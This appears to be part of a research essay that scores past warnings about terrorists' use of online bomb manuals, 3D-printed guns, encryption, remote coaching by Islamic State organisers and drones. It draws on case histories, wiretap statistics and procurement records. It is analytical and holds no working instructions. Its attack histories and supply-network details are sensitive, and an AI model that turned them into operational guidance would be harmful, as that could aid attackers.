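Online learning became more common, reaching 76% among offenders since 2012, but the number of offenders per year did not rise much over the same period. If online instructions had been turning many more people into capable terrorists, that number should have risen more, although better policing could have hidden some of the effect.

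Bomb plotters were more likely than other attack plotters to have learned online (odds ratio 3.34). An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when a behaviour is common. If half of the other plotters had learned online, this ratio would mean that about 77% of the bomb plotters did. The difference makes sense, because someone planning a stabbing has little to look up. Plotters who had attended training camps were also more likely to have learned online, so the internet seems to have supplemented in-person training more often than it replaced it.

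The evidence is less clear on whether lone attackers relied on the internet more than groups did. The article's abstract says that members of a cell were more likely to learn online, but its results section says that lone attackers were, with an odds ratio of 2.64. The results section fits Gill and colleagues' explanation that people in a group can ask one another. But *Same Kind of Different* (Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson, 2017) points out that one member of a cell may download a manual and hand it to the rest. Press reports would then record only one online learner, even though several people used the manual.

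They also ask whether a few crude searches should count as learning, and suggest that some bomb plotters went online only to check what an acquaintance had told them. In either case, 54% would overestimate real learning. But missing information biases the figure downward, because the coders recorded a behaviour as absent whenever they found no evidence of it.

The one in ten who overcame a hurdle come closest to showing uplift. Gill and colleagues illustrate this with the 2007 London and Glasgow plot, which Kenney used to show how little skill the plotters had. They found answers online to some of their technical questions, but other problems kept them from building working bombs. The study doesn't compare the success rates of plotters who did and didn't learn online, so it can't show how many of the others benefited.

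### *Inspire* and the bombs that worked

In the summer of 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine with simple bomb-making instructions for readers who would never visit a training camp. Choosing simple devices was a shrewd response to the problem Kenney had described, since they demand less skill.

The article's promise was still too optimistic. The American television programme *MythBusters* tested the main igniting material it recommended on a vastly larger scale and produced impressive flames but no explosion. When New York police arrested Jose Pimentel in 2011 for trying to follow the article, they built three bombs of the type he wanted, blew up a car with them and showed the video at a press conference. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, suspect that the police used a better filling than Pimentel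 would have, and doubt that he could have set off three bombs at once.

A review of 61 cases since September 2001 in which Islamist extremists had targeted, or apparently targeted, the United States found that the internet had sometimes helped plotters but had "scarcely ever been necessary". Several had searched for bomb-making information, but only the brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 had used it to build a successful bomb. Just one group had tried to organise a plot almost entirely online. Its leader, a lecturer in Beirut, recruited seven people to bomb a train tunnel in New York, but the conspirators never met in person and none of them reached the United States.

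This review doesn't prove that uplift is low, for two reasons. First, Mueller and Stewart consider whether a tool was necessary, but a tool can raise an attacker's chances a good deal without being necessary. Second, the low success rate partly reflects policing. In eleven of their cases, the plotters looked for like-minded people online and usually ended up in contact with the FBI. When an undercover agent supplies a fake bomb, nobody learns whether the plotter could have built a real one.

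Later attacks in the United States also had mixed results. In December 2015 a married couple shot fourteen people dead in San Bernardino, California, but the bomb they left at the scene did not explode. The husband had earlier studied *Inspire* with a friend. In September 2016 Ahmad Khan Rahimi, who had copies of the magazine, set off a bomb in New York that injured about thirty people, but a second bomb he had placed nearby failed.

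The most damaging counter-example to Kenney's argument is Anders Breivik, who killed eight people in Oslo with a car bomb in 2011 after gathering most of his technical knowledge online. He had no known instructor, but he rented a farm where he could work for weeks without neighbours watching and set off a small test device. Kenney was right that a bomber needs practice, but Breivik got it without joining a group or attending a camp.

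The sources of knowledge in the main cases were as follows.

| Attack | Learned online | Learned in person or by practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, 2004 | Downloaded a course of doubtful influence | Criminal experience and a contact with access to explosives | About 190 killed |
| London, 2005 | No important role established | Two of the four trained in Pakistan | 52 killed, plus the bombers |
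| London and Glasgow, 2007 | Researched bomb-making | No training established | No victims killed |
| Oslo, 2011 | Most of the technical knowledge | Practised alone on a farm | 8 killed by the bomb |
| Boston, 2013 | Worked from *Inspire* | Outside help suspected, never established | 3 killed, more than 260 injured |
| Manchester, 2017 | Instructions available, their role uncertain | Probably had training or help in Libya | 22 killed, plus the bomber |

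The Boston bombers may not have relied on online instructions alone. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, the surviving brother, told investigators that they had learned from *Inspire*. But prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that the pair would have found the bombs difficult to build without training or assistance. Dzhokhar's brother, Tamerlan, had spent about six months in Russia in 2012, but investigators never publicly identified a trainer.

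The Manchester bomber, Salman Abedi, had an accomplice, his brother Hashem. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the brothers had probably received some training or help in Libya. They may also have used online instructions, and nobody has established how much each source contributed. The case is weak evidence that attackers can teach themselves, even though the instructions were easy to find.

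The three deadliest bombings in the table all involved known or probable help from other people. Six famous attacks can't establish a rule, and those three plots also involved more people than Breivik's. But the table does suggest that an estimate of how many people someone could kill working alone from manuals shouldn't be based on the death tolls in Madrid or Manchester.

Whether the instructions helped the successful readers also depends on what other attacks they could have carried out. The political scientist Louis Klarevas, whom Mueller and Stewart cite, thinks a handgun could easily have killed more people than the Boston bombs. Breivik shot 69 people dead after his bomb had killed eight, although the explosion also drew police attention to central Oslo. In Boston, however, the bombs injured more people than most attackers could have with a handgun. The instructions may therefore have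 made that attack more harmful, but a stronger claim is hard to support because it is uncertain whether the bombers had outside help.

### Printed guns

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, and it does some of the skilled work that a person following a manual has to do. Printed guns therefore test a different version of the alarm about online weapon instructions.

In May 2013 an American group published files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department had the group remove them within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. Senator Charles Schumer said that a terrorist could in effect open a gun factory in a garage. The Department of Homeland Security warned that printed guns might endanger the public and that limiting access to the files might be impossible. Because the department said only what might happen, its warning can't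 be scored as right or wrong, but Schumer claimed that terrorists already had the capability he described.

Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two pistols from instructions posted online, and one burst when they fired it. By the five-year cut-off in May 2018, no terrorist was known to have killed anyone with a printed gun.

Seventeen months later, Stephan Balliet attacked the synagogue in Halle. He wanted to prove that improvised weapons were viable. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues cite a description of his guns as a mixture of steel, wood and printed plastic, so printing had replaced only part of the work of making them. A locked door kept him out of the synagogue, and he killed two people elsewhere with guns that kept jamming. By comparison, the gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, earlier that year had bought his firearms legally.

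But Balliet was in Germany, where buying a gun legally requires a licence and background checks. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues note that making his own may have helped him escape the authorities' attention. Even unreliable guns could have been an advantage if his realistic alternative was a knife or no attack at all, but they were a handicap if he could have bought a gun illegally. Without knowing which alternative he had, a scorer should leave the fourth level blank.

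Printed guns improved after 2013. Newer designs combined plastic with metal parts that people could buy or make, and some could fire repeatedly. In 2022 British courts jailed members of a far-right group who had tried to make a printed pistol. In October 2023 a Finnish court convicted three neo-Nazis of terrorist offences after they had made printed semi-automatic weapons. Police stopped both groups before they killed anyone.

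Fighters resisting Myanmar's military government took 3D-printed guns into combat after the 2021 coup. As they captured or bought factory-made weapons, many came to prefer those. Printing seems to have helped them most when ordinary guns were scarce, so it would help an attacker more in Finland or Britain than in most of the United States.

One American killing after the ten-year cut-off used this newer technology, according to the police. In December 2024 a gunman murdered the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, and police said the man they arrested was carrying a partly printed pistol. A judge dismissed the state terrorism charges against him in September 2025, so it is doubtful whether the murder belongs in a count of terrorist attacks. Because so many guns are for sale in the United States, the advantage of printing one was more likely the lack of a serial number than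 access to a weapon.

### Scores

The table scores each claim at five and ten years, including Kenney's, because sceptics can be wrong too.

| Claim | Cut-offs | What happened | Candidate signals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and ATF, 1997: bomb-making instructions will keep playing a significant role | 2002, 2007 | Use and a successful attack by 1999; gain over print not shown | Manuals; official demonstration; agency statistics | Right about use, unproven on gain |
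| Weimann, 2006: the internet is a university for self-taught terrorists | 2011, 2016 | Wide reading and little organised teaching; Oslo a serious exception | Manuals; a limited training effort by one al-Qaeda branch | Mostly a false alarm |
| Kenney, 2010: online material is a poor substitute for practical training | 2015, 2020 | Many failed bombs; Breivik practised alone | Manuals; training units and camps, mostly offline | Mostly right, but Oslo is a possible miss |
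| *Inspire*, 2010: a reader can build an effective bomb at home | 2015, 2020 | Working bombs in Boston and New York, several failures elsewhere | Manuals | Right in a few cases; Boston a possible real gain |
| Schumer, 2013: printers give terrorists a gun factory | 2018, 2023 | No known killing by 2018; Halle and several foiled plots by 2023 | Consumer product that takes over some skilled work; digital designs as manuals; public demonstrations | False alarm at five years; use but no proven gain at ten |

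## Encryption and the remote direction of attacks

In July 1997 Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told a Senate committee that widespread strong encryption, with no spare key for the police, "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". The FBI later called this "going dark", meaning that investigators have the legal authority to read something but cannot. Officials and journalists have repeated the warning since, notably during a scare about messages hidden in auction photographs, after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and after the Paris attacks of 2015.

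When two people use end-to-end encryption, only their devices hold the keys that make their messages readable, so neither the company carrying the messages nor anyone tapping the network can read them. Most of the surrounding evidence stays visible. The company may still know which accounts contacted each other and when, and police who seize and unlock a phone can often read the messages stored on it. Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, add that encryption doesn't protect against someone who poses as the intended recipient, as an informant does. Phone locks use a separate kind of encryption that protects stored data, and people often confuse the two in public debate.

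### The 1997 warning and the hidden pictures

Freeh could point to the case of Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and had kept encrypted files about a plot against airliners on a laptop that police seized in Manila. Freeh wanted encryption products to let police recover the keys. Congress never required this, and in 2000 the government relaxed its export controls on strong encryption, so the safeguard he asked for can't explain what happened next.

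The warning had no deadline, so it is judged here at 2002 and 2007. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used ordinary email and telephones, and referred to their targets by code words such as the names of university faculties. In the American courts' yearly Wiretap Report, no jurisdiction reported a wiretap that encryption had made unreadable until 2012. The warning was therefore a false alarm at both dates. But Freeh was talking about *widespread* use, and few people used encrypted messaging in 2007 because the programs were awkward. His warning, if right at all, came almost twenty years early.

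Alarm about messages hidden in pictures began in February 2001, when USA Today reported that terrorists were using this technique, called steganography, on the internet. Wired News named eBay and Amazon as sites they used. In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) noted that the USA Today article gave no technical details that a reader could check, and that other outlets repeated it anyway. They decided to search for hidden messages themselves.

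Provos and Honeyman's software downloaded two million images linked to eBay auctions. Hiding a message in an image slightly disturbs its statistics, and a program that searched for those disturbances flagged about 17,000 images. The researchers expected nearly all of these to be false positives, since even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes in two million images. About 15,000 of the flagged images appeared to contain messages hidden with one program, so a cluster of sixty computers tried to open those by guessing passwords from a dictionary. The computers cracked the test images that the researchers had planted with known passwords, but they found no genuine hidden message.

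The search could have missed hidden messages. The detector missed between 15% and 60% of test messages hidden with that program, and an earlier study had found nearly a quarter of people's passwords easy to guess. Using the worse detection figure, the search would have found about one real message in ten (0.4 × 0.25). If the auctions had contained thirty such messages, the chance of finding none would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The calculation is rough because terrorists may choose better passwords than most people and the detector could not detect messages hidden with the newest software. Provos and Honeyman, who had searched only eBay at that point, considered both possibilities and still thought it most likely that nobody was using the technique to any significant extent.

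One real case came just after the ten-year cut-off. In May 2011 German police arrested a suspected al-Qaeda member in Berlin and recovered more than a hundred of the group's documents hidden in a video file on his memory card. So al-Qaeda did use steganography, but to carry an archive past a search rather than to post secret orders on an auction site.

### After Snowden and after Paris

Jihadists were using encryption before Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Al-Qaeda released its own program in 2007, and the first issue of *Inspire* explained how to use the second version. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues reviewed those instructions and found the software clunky, since users had to enter their keys by hand. After 2013, technology companies made encryption easy for everyone to use. WhatsApp started to introduce end-to-end encryption in November 2014, and terrorists could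 get it by installing an ordinary messaging app.

Snowden's contribution to this is less clear. Two firms that monitored jihadist websites disagreed about it in 2014. Recorded Future counted several new encryption tools in the months after his leaks, while Flashpoint saw no significant change in the methods jihadists used. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. The leaks plausibly did speed it up, but the seven-year figure came from the National Security Agency's own projections and nobody outside the agency could check it.

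James Comey, the second FBI director after Freeh, made a more specific claim in July 2015, when he told the Senate that the Islamic State was finding American recruits on Twitter and then moving them to encrypted apps. Court records later showed that he was right. In December he gave the example of two men who had attacked a cartoon contest in Garland, Texas. One of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas on the morning of the attack, and the FBI could not read any of them. It later emerged that the FBI already had another way into the plot, because an undercover agent had been in touch with one of the attackers and had driven to the event himself.

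After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, predicted within days that investigators would find the attackers had used commercial encrypted apps. The evidence was mixed. Police found a phone that the attackers had thrown away near the Bataclan concert hall. Someone had installed Telegram, a messaging app with an encrypted mode, on the phone on the afternoon of the attacks. Police recovered no Telegram messages, but they did recover an ordinary text message saying that the attack was starting. French police also found that the attackers had relied heavily on new, disposable phones. After related bombings in Brussels four months later, Belgian police retrieved a discarded laptop with recordings addressed to an organiser in Syria.

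Telegram may well have helped the Paris attackers. The absence of recovered messages is consistent with successful encryption, but also with the attackers hardly having used the app. Investigators could establish other advantages: several attackers had fought in Syria, they planned face to face, and they had safe houses. A scorer can record that the attackers used an encrypted app, but should leave blank how much it helped them.

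### The count of 7,775 locked phones

In January 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that in fiscal year 2017 the bureau had failed to get into 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search, and that each related to a specific subject, defendant, victim or threat. Attorney General Jeff Sessions repeated the figure. In *Why Jimmy Can't Count*, Pfefferkorn traces similar numbers in official speeches and testimony back to June 2017, and says the FBI relied on its inflated count when it asked Congress for $21.6 million to deal with "going dark".

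Meyer (2018), in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*, puts the real number between 1,000 and 2,000, so the FBI had overstated it by a factor of roughly four to eight. ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones while arguing for workarounds* cites an internal estimate of about 1,200, which officials expected to change as an audit continued.

The error began in April 2016, when the FBI started combining records from three databases. Because of programming errors, a phone listed in more than one database could be counted several times. According to a Forbes report that Pfefferkorn cites, a contractor had not removed the duplicates and had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. A later test of the method did not catch the flaw. The total included several thousand devices that did not exist, so Wray's remark about a specific threat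 behind every device can't have been true of the whole count.

The bad count also exaggerated the trend. The FBI had reported 880 inaccessible devices for 2016, so the 7,775 reported for 2017 looked like a ninefold rise in one year. If the true 2017 figure was 1,200 and the 2016 figure was correct, the rise was 36%. Meyer notes that the 2016 figure may be wrong too.

Pfefferkorn argues that people who wanted a law on encryption had little reason to look hard at a figure that helped them, though she doesn't accuse the FBI of inventing it. She had a precedent in the FBI's response to the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, when it asked a court to make Apple help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that one FBI section chief had avoided searching thoroughly for an outside company that could do the job, and was upset when a colleague found one, because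 the court case could no longer go on. The digital rights group EFF had also been sceptical of the 7,775 figure, asking why the FBI still faced so many locked phones when firms such as Cellebrite and Grayshift could reportedly get into even the newest ones.

An agency that wants new powers will publish alarming statistics when a danger is growing, and may well do so when it isn't. The publication of such a statistic is therefore weak evidence of growing danger, with a likelihood ratio probably close to 1, unless outsiders can inspect the underlying records. Even a correct count of locked phones would not have shown how many of the investigations involved terrorism or how many failed because of the lock, which are the figures a forecaster most needs.

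### What wiretaps and court cases show

The Wiretap Report is a better source because prosecutors and judges must file returns under a fixed legal definition. Its figures below cover four years and combine federal and state wiretaps.

| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encountered encryption | Officials could not read the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,491 | 16 | 0 |
| 2013 | 3,576 | 41 | 9 |
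| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 |

The share of authorised wiretaps that encountered messages investigators could not read rose from almost nothing to about 14% in six years. Critics of the FBI had cited the early figures as evidence that "going dark", the loss of access to communications because of encryption, was a myth. By 2019 the figures no longer supported that claim. The timing of the rise fits the spread of encryption in ordinary apps.

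These figures probably understate the problem, since police are unlikely to seek a wiretap on someone they know uses an encrypted app. They are also weak evidence about terrorism, because most of the wiretaps concern drugs and the report excludes surveillance under the separate law on foreign intelligence, which the FBI often uses against suspected terrorists.

Encryption that defeats a wiretap doesn't necessarily prevent a conviction. *Going dark?* (2023), by Pieter Hartel and Rolf van Wegberg, used published judgments from Dutch criminal courts to compare cases in which offenders had relied on encrypted communication with cases in which they had not. It found that prosecutors appeared to be equally successful in both.

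The equal conviction rates are good evidence against the claim that encryption makes offenders impossible to convict. But a case reaches court only after the police have found enough evidence, so the comparison leaves out investigations that encryption stopped early. The Dutch police were also unusually good at getting round encryption. In 2016 they seized the servers of Ennetcom, a company that sold encrypted phones, and in 2020 they and the French police read messages from a similar network, EncroChat, in bulk. The equal rates may partly reflect that expensive work.

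### What the police would say

The police's strongest argument concerns harm that nobody discovers. Many reports of child sexual abuse start with a company scanning messages it can read, and courts can't convict abusers whom no one reports. The American clearing house for these reports received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Some of the fall came from a new option for companies to bundle related reports. Adjusting for that, the centre counted 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024. It suspected that Meta's move to end-to-end encryption explained part of the remaining fall. If so, the abuse continued but the evidence of it disappeared, and conviction rates would not show this.

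Speed is a related problem in terrorism cases. Police can often read a plotter's messages from his phone after an attack, which helps to convict his accomplices but comes too late to protect the victims.

Opponents reply that a way for the police to read encrypted messages is also a target for thieves and foreign spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, although the government's own police had warned about it for decades.

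By the start of 2026, governments had not settled whether police should have access to encrypted data. Britain secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup protection from British customers. After American objections, Britain reportedly replaced the order with a narrower one covering only British users. The European Commission promised a technology roadmap for 2026 on how police might lawfully access encrypted data. The dispute is now mostly about ordinary crime, child abuse and espionage, and the evidence on terrorism alone would not settle it.

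### The remote coaches

Terrorists did benefit from encrypted messaging between 2014 and 2017. A remote coach is a terrorist organiser who guides an attacker step by step through online messages. HSToday credits the researchers Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser with first identifying remotely coached attacks as a distinct kind of plot, in 2015. Such plots are distinct because the attacker is in sustained contact with the organiser but has never met them or trained or fought with the group.

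The Islamic State had a department for attacks abroad, which assigned coaches to countries by their nationality and languages. The best-known English-speaking coach was Junaid Hussain, a British hacker in Raqqa, Syria, who belonged to a group of about a dozen that the FBI called "the Legion". Rachid Kassim, a former social worker, coached French recruits through Telegram. Bahrun Naim also used Telegram to coach Indonesians, and he often sent them money.

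Three counts give an idea of the scale.

| Sample | Plots | Contact with organisers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, January 2014 to May 2017 (Simcox) | 142 | 64 in contact with a foreign group, 27 of them only electronically |
| Europe, 2014 to October 2016 (Nesser and colleagues) | 38 linked to the Islamic State | 19 with online instruction |
| United States, March 2014 to March 2017 (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens) | 38 | At least 8 with a remote coach |

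The first figure comes from Simcox (2017), in *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014*, who relied on press reports. Electronic contact is a broader category than coaching and could mean no more than an oath of loyalty. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, agree that organisers were instructing more terrorists online but argue that less had changed than most people assumed. The American count comes from Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, who used court filings and interviews and call the method a game changer.

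All three include plots that police stopped. That is the right choice, because counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe, according to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023). But some of the stopped plots might never have led to attacks, even if police had not intervened.

The coaches did badly in the United States. Emanuel Lutchman of Rochester, New York, planned an attack for New Year's Eve 2015 with encouragement from a coach in Syria, but all three of his accomplices were working for the FBI. The same coach sent $700 to a former national guardsman, Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, and introduced him to a contact who was an FBI informant. Hussain had links to at least eight plots in the United States, Britain and Australia during four months of 2015, and none of the plots killed a victim.

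Kassim did more damage. In July 2016 two of his followers murdered an elderly priest in his church in Normandy. They had lived more than 400 miles apart and met in person only shortly before the attack, and the French authorities believe Kassim introduced them. The authorities also think he was in contact with a man who had killed a police officer and his partner the month before. Naim's eight known or suspected plots included an attack in Jakarta that killed four civilians.

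Together, these cases involved about 28 plots, counting only Kassim's French ones from 2016, and killed seven victims, or one for every four plots. In Simcox's data, the 30 plots that involved someone with foreign training or combat experience killed 178 people, or about six per plot. Only five of the 30 caused any casualties, but those included the Paris and Brussels attacks. On this evidence, remote coaching was a very poor substitute for attending a training camp.

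Uplift is better measured by comparing coached plotters with other untrained plotters. The remaining 112 plots in Simcox's data killed 149 people, 108 of them in two attacks: the lorry attack in Nice, where nobody has shown any contact with organisers abroad, and the Manchester bombing, whose perpetrator probably did have training. Without those two attacks, untrained plotters killed about one person for every three plots, much the same as coached plotters. The comparison is crude because the two groups overlap and the list of coached plots is incomplete. One disputed case is the man who killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in December 2016. He had been in touch with Islamic State members, and counting him as coached would raise the coached total from seven deaths to nineteen.

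Coaching seems to have produced more plots rather than deadlier ones. France had 12 plots in 2015 and 24 in 2016, and Simcox connects half of the 2016 total to Kassim. Without those 12, the number would not have risen. Some of his recruits might have turned to violence without him, but many were teenagers, and several had no connection with one another until he put them in touch.

### Encryption, social media or the adviser?

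The evidence that encryption helps terrorists direct attacks remotely comes mainly from two attacks in Germany in July 2016. An asylum seeker attacked passengers on a train near Würzburg, and six days later another blew himself up outside a wine bar in Ansbach. The attacks wounded about 20 people, and none of the victims died. Both men had been messaging an Islamic State coach until the last moments, and the police had no warning. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that encryption, which shielded the two men throughout, was the key difference from Hussain's failed plots.

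Their own account complicates this. Hussain also routinely moved his recruits to encrypted apps. His weakness was that he first met them on Twitter, where a single message to a known terrorist could attract police attention. Some recruits also failed to delete their messages. The improvement by 2016 was in the secrecy of the first contact, which depends on who can see that two people are talking. The comparison is also imperfect, because many of Hussain's recruits lived in the United States, where the FBI had many informants, and one of the German attacks needed little preparation. We know what the coach wrote in the German cases only because the conversations came to light afterwards.

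Terrorists could direct attackers before encryption was easy to use, and authorities who can read messages may still fail to recognise a plot in them. Anwar al-Awlaki, the al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen, advised recruits by email. The FBI intercepted his correspondence with Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, and judged it harmless. Hasan then killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009.

The Islamic State recruited through social media. Its supporters ran more than 46,000 Twitter accounts in late 2014, with about 1,000 followers each on average. Coaches could pick out enthusiasts there, but the same openness exposed them. Communications technology has helped governments in other ways too. In *Terrorists Are Using Drones Now. And That's Not the Worst of It*, Gartenstein-Ross and Cianciolo (2017) cite research finding that mobile phone coverage reduced insurgent violence in Iraq, probably because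 civilians could inform on insurgents more safely. They thought the advantage had since passed to the militants and told readers to "brace for worse".

The best evidence on encryption is what happened afterwards, when the technology kept spreading but the coaching declined. The Islamic State lost its territory, and air strikes killed Hussain, Kassim and several of their colleagues. *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (Danish Institute for International Studies, 2025) describes relatively few Islamic State plots in Europe in the years after 2019, then a rise from the second half of 2022. If encryption had been the main cause, plots should have kept increasing as more apps adopted it. Encryption probably made coaching safer, but the supply of coaches who had a safe place to work and an organisation behind them mattered more.

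The adviser's own contribution is clearest in Ansbach. The bomber had meant to attack a music festival, but he found security checks at the entrance and began to lose his nerve. His adviser reassured him and told him to choose an easier target, which he did. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues think he might otherwise have given up. Kassim also made a real contribution by introducing the two men who killed the priest.

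Remote direction did not visibly change total harm. Hegghammer's *The Future of Jihadism in Europe* counts 273 people killed by jihadists in Europe from 2014 to 2016, more than the 267 killed in all earlier years combined. But about nine in ten of the 2014 to 2016 deaths came from the attacks in Paris in November 2015, Brussels and Nice. Trained cells carried out the Paris and Brussels attacks, and the Nice attacker had no known remote coach.

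### Why a coach is more like a chatbot than a manual is

Readers of *Inspire* all got the same instructions, and no one checked whether they had understood them. A coach answers the recruit's own questions, adjusts the plan when circumstances change, and notices fear. A chatbot can do much of that, at any hour. The coaches are therefore a closer precedent for AI than online manuals are. Their record suggests looking for harm from attackers who would have dropped out without a chatbot's help, as well as from new technical abilities.

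A chatbot differs from a remote coach in ways that make it both more and less useful to an attacker. Coaches were scarce, and air strikes killed some of them, whereas a chatbot can hold many conversations at once. But a coach wanted the attack to happen, and he could send money, introduce accomplices and promise that the Islamic State would honour the attacker. Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with an attack, and may keep a record of them. Like a chatbot, a coach such as Hussain could not see whom he was dealing with, and he had to rely on recruits' own accounts of their competence and their friends' loyalty.

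### Scores

| Claim | Cut-offs | What happened | Candidate signals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeh, 1997: widespread encryption will devastate policing and the prevention of terrorism | 2002, 2007 | No unreadable wiretaps reported by either date; encrypted messaging still rare | None clearly visible | False alarm at both dates; some loss of wiretaps much later |
| USA Today and Wired News, 2001: terrorists hide messages in online pictures | 2006, 2011 | None found in two million images; one hidden archive on a memory card in May 2011 | None clearly visible | False alarm |
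| Comey, 2015: the Islamic State finds recruits on Twitter and moves them to encrypted apps | 2020, 2025 | Confirmed by court records; several small attacks with a coach's help | Consumer product that takes over skilled work; dedicated unit with a safe base; propaganda | Right about use; a real gain, with few deaths |
| Morell, 2015: investigators will find that the Paris attackers used encrypted apps | 2020, 2025 | Telegram installed on one phone, no messages recovered; ordinary texts and disposable phones | Consumer product; training and combat experience in Syria | Partly right about use, gain unproven |
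| Wray, 2018: encryption locked the FBI out of 7,775 devices in a year | None, a claim about the past | Probably 1,000 to 2,000 | Agency statistics | Wrong by a factor of about four to eight |
| Gartenstein-Ross and Cianciolo, 2017: brace for worse | 2022, 2027 | Relatively few Islamic State plots in Europe after 2019, rising from late 2022 | Consumer products; dedicated unit, already losing its territory; use in combat | Not borne out in Europe at five years; pending at ten |

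## Drones in war zones and in the West

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, steered by radio or flown along a route programmed in advance. Warnings about terrorist drones began well before the 2010s, when quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that can hover and largely steady themselves, became common consumer products. The first forecasters therefore imagined something closer to a small missile.

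### Forecasts before cheap quadcopters

In about 2005, Gormley's *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* examined two ways terrorists might get such a weapon. They could launch a converted anti-ship missile from a freighter, or turn a kit-built aeroplane into an unmanned one. He thought the missile was beyond a small group without a state's help. Iraq's engineers had expected a similar conversion to take three to five years, and dropped the project in 2002 for fear of UN inspectors. The aeroplane, he estimated, would take at least two years of determined work and some outside help. He called this a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat".

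Gormley's main reason was tacit knowledge. Anyone could buy the parts, but making them work together reliably took engineering experience. Bruce Simpson, a New Zealander, said in 2003 that he had proved a terrorist could build a cruise missile in a suburban garage, but his government stopped him before he had tested it. Gormley also saw how his assessment could go out of date, because new companies were selling everything needed for unmanned flight. He was right, but he mentioned model aircraft only as an alternative that could carry little, and the breakthrough came from drones of roughly that size.

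In May 2006 a news report described remote-controlled aircraft as widely available and "virtually unstoppable". Its examples included nine small planes that Colombian soldiers had found at a FARC rebel base in 2002, and an aircraft that Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, flew over Israel in 2005. Schneier (2006), in *The Ultimate Terrorist Threat*, mocked the report as hype about a "movie-plot threat". When a reader objected, he replied that such an attack was obviously practical, as movie-plot threats always are. He objected to the attention it received. Several other readers pointed out that a car bomb carries far more than a small plane, and that a suicide bomber needs no remote control.

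The news report was a false alarm at both five and ten years if it is read as a forecast that terrorists would soon attack in this way. The ten-year verdict was close, because a terrorist drone first killed someone five months after the cut-off.

In 2008, RAND researchers made a more careful assessment, comparing drones and cruise missiles with vest bombs, car bombs and mortars from the attacker's point of view. According to SpaceNews, they concluded that drones and cruise missiles were a "niche threat" to the United States, which had porous borders and many poorly defended targets that an attacker could hit more cheaply by other means. Such weapons would appeal mainly to someone who needed to get past defences or strike several places at once. The researchers advised the government to spend on police work and on limiting the spread of the technology, rather than on sensors and interceptors.

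RAND's assessment was right at both of its cut-offs, 2013 and 2018. But it concerned attacks inside the United States, so it can't be scored as a forecast about wars, where the targets are armed soldiers and a car bomb has to get past them. Other experts gave the subject little thought. The terrorism researcher Daveed Gartenstein-Ross later admitted that he had dismissed the concern.

### How the Islamic State built its programme

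From 2014, the Islamic State used drones to scout and to film its battles. Hezbollah reportedly dropped a bomb from a consumer drone on Syrian rebels in August 2016, before the Islamic State did, but the Islamic State was the first group to drop bombs this way on a large scale with equipment it had bought for itself.

Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, pieced together how the group managed this from court records, captured documents and drones that investigators had found in Iraq. One buying network belonged to two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, who ran technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015, the network bought drone parts and related equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada, sometimes under false names. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed the same order with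 the same company twelve times, for a total of more than $16,000. Many of the goods went to Sanliurfa, a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the Islamic State then held. One seller cancelled an order because of a problem with the address, and Turkish officials held up another shipment. Most of the purchases went through and appear to have been legal.

An FBI agent told Rassler that those early purchases seemed to be for a project to counter the American drones hunting the group, so they were probably not for armed drones. In December 2015 an air strike killed Sujan, and police arrested several of his associates in Britain and Bangladesh. Sobuj set up again in Spain, where he concentrated on complete consumer drones and parts for turning them into weapons. Spanish police arrested him in September 2017, when the programme was already in decline.

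The brothers were not the only suppliers. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, identified seven retailers from nine captured drones, none of which had sold to the brothers in 2014 and 2015. The two sets of records cover at least sixteen companies in seven countries. One drone came from an Indian website in August 2016. Someone activated it that November, apparently in Britain, and it turned up in northern Iraq soon afterwards.

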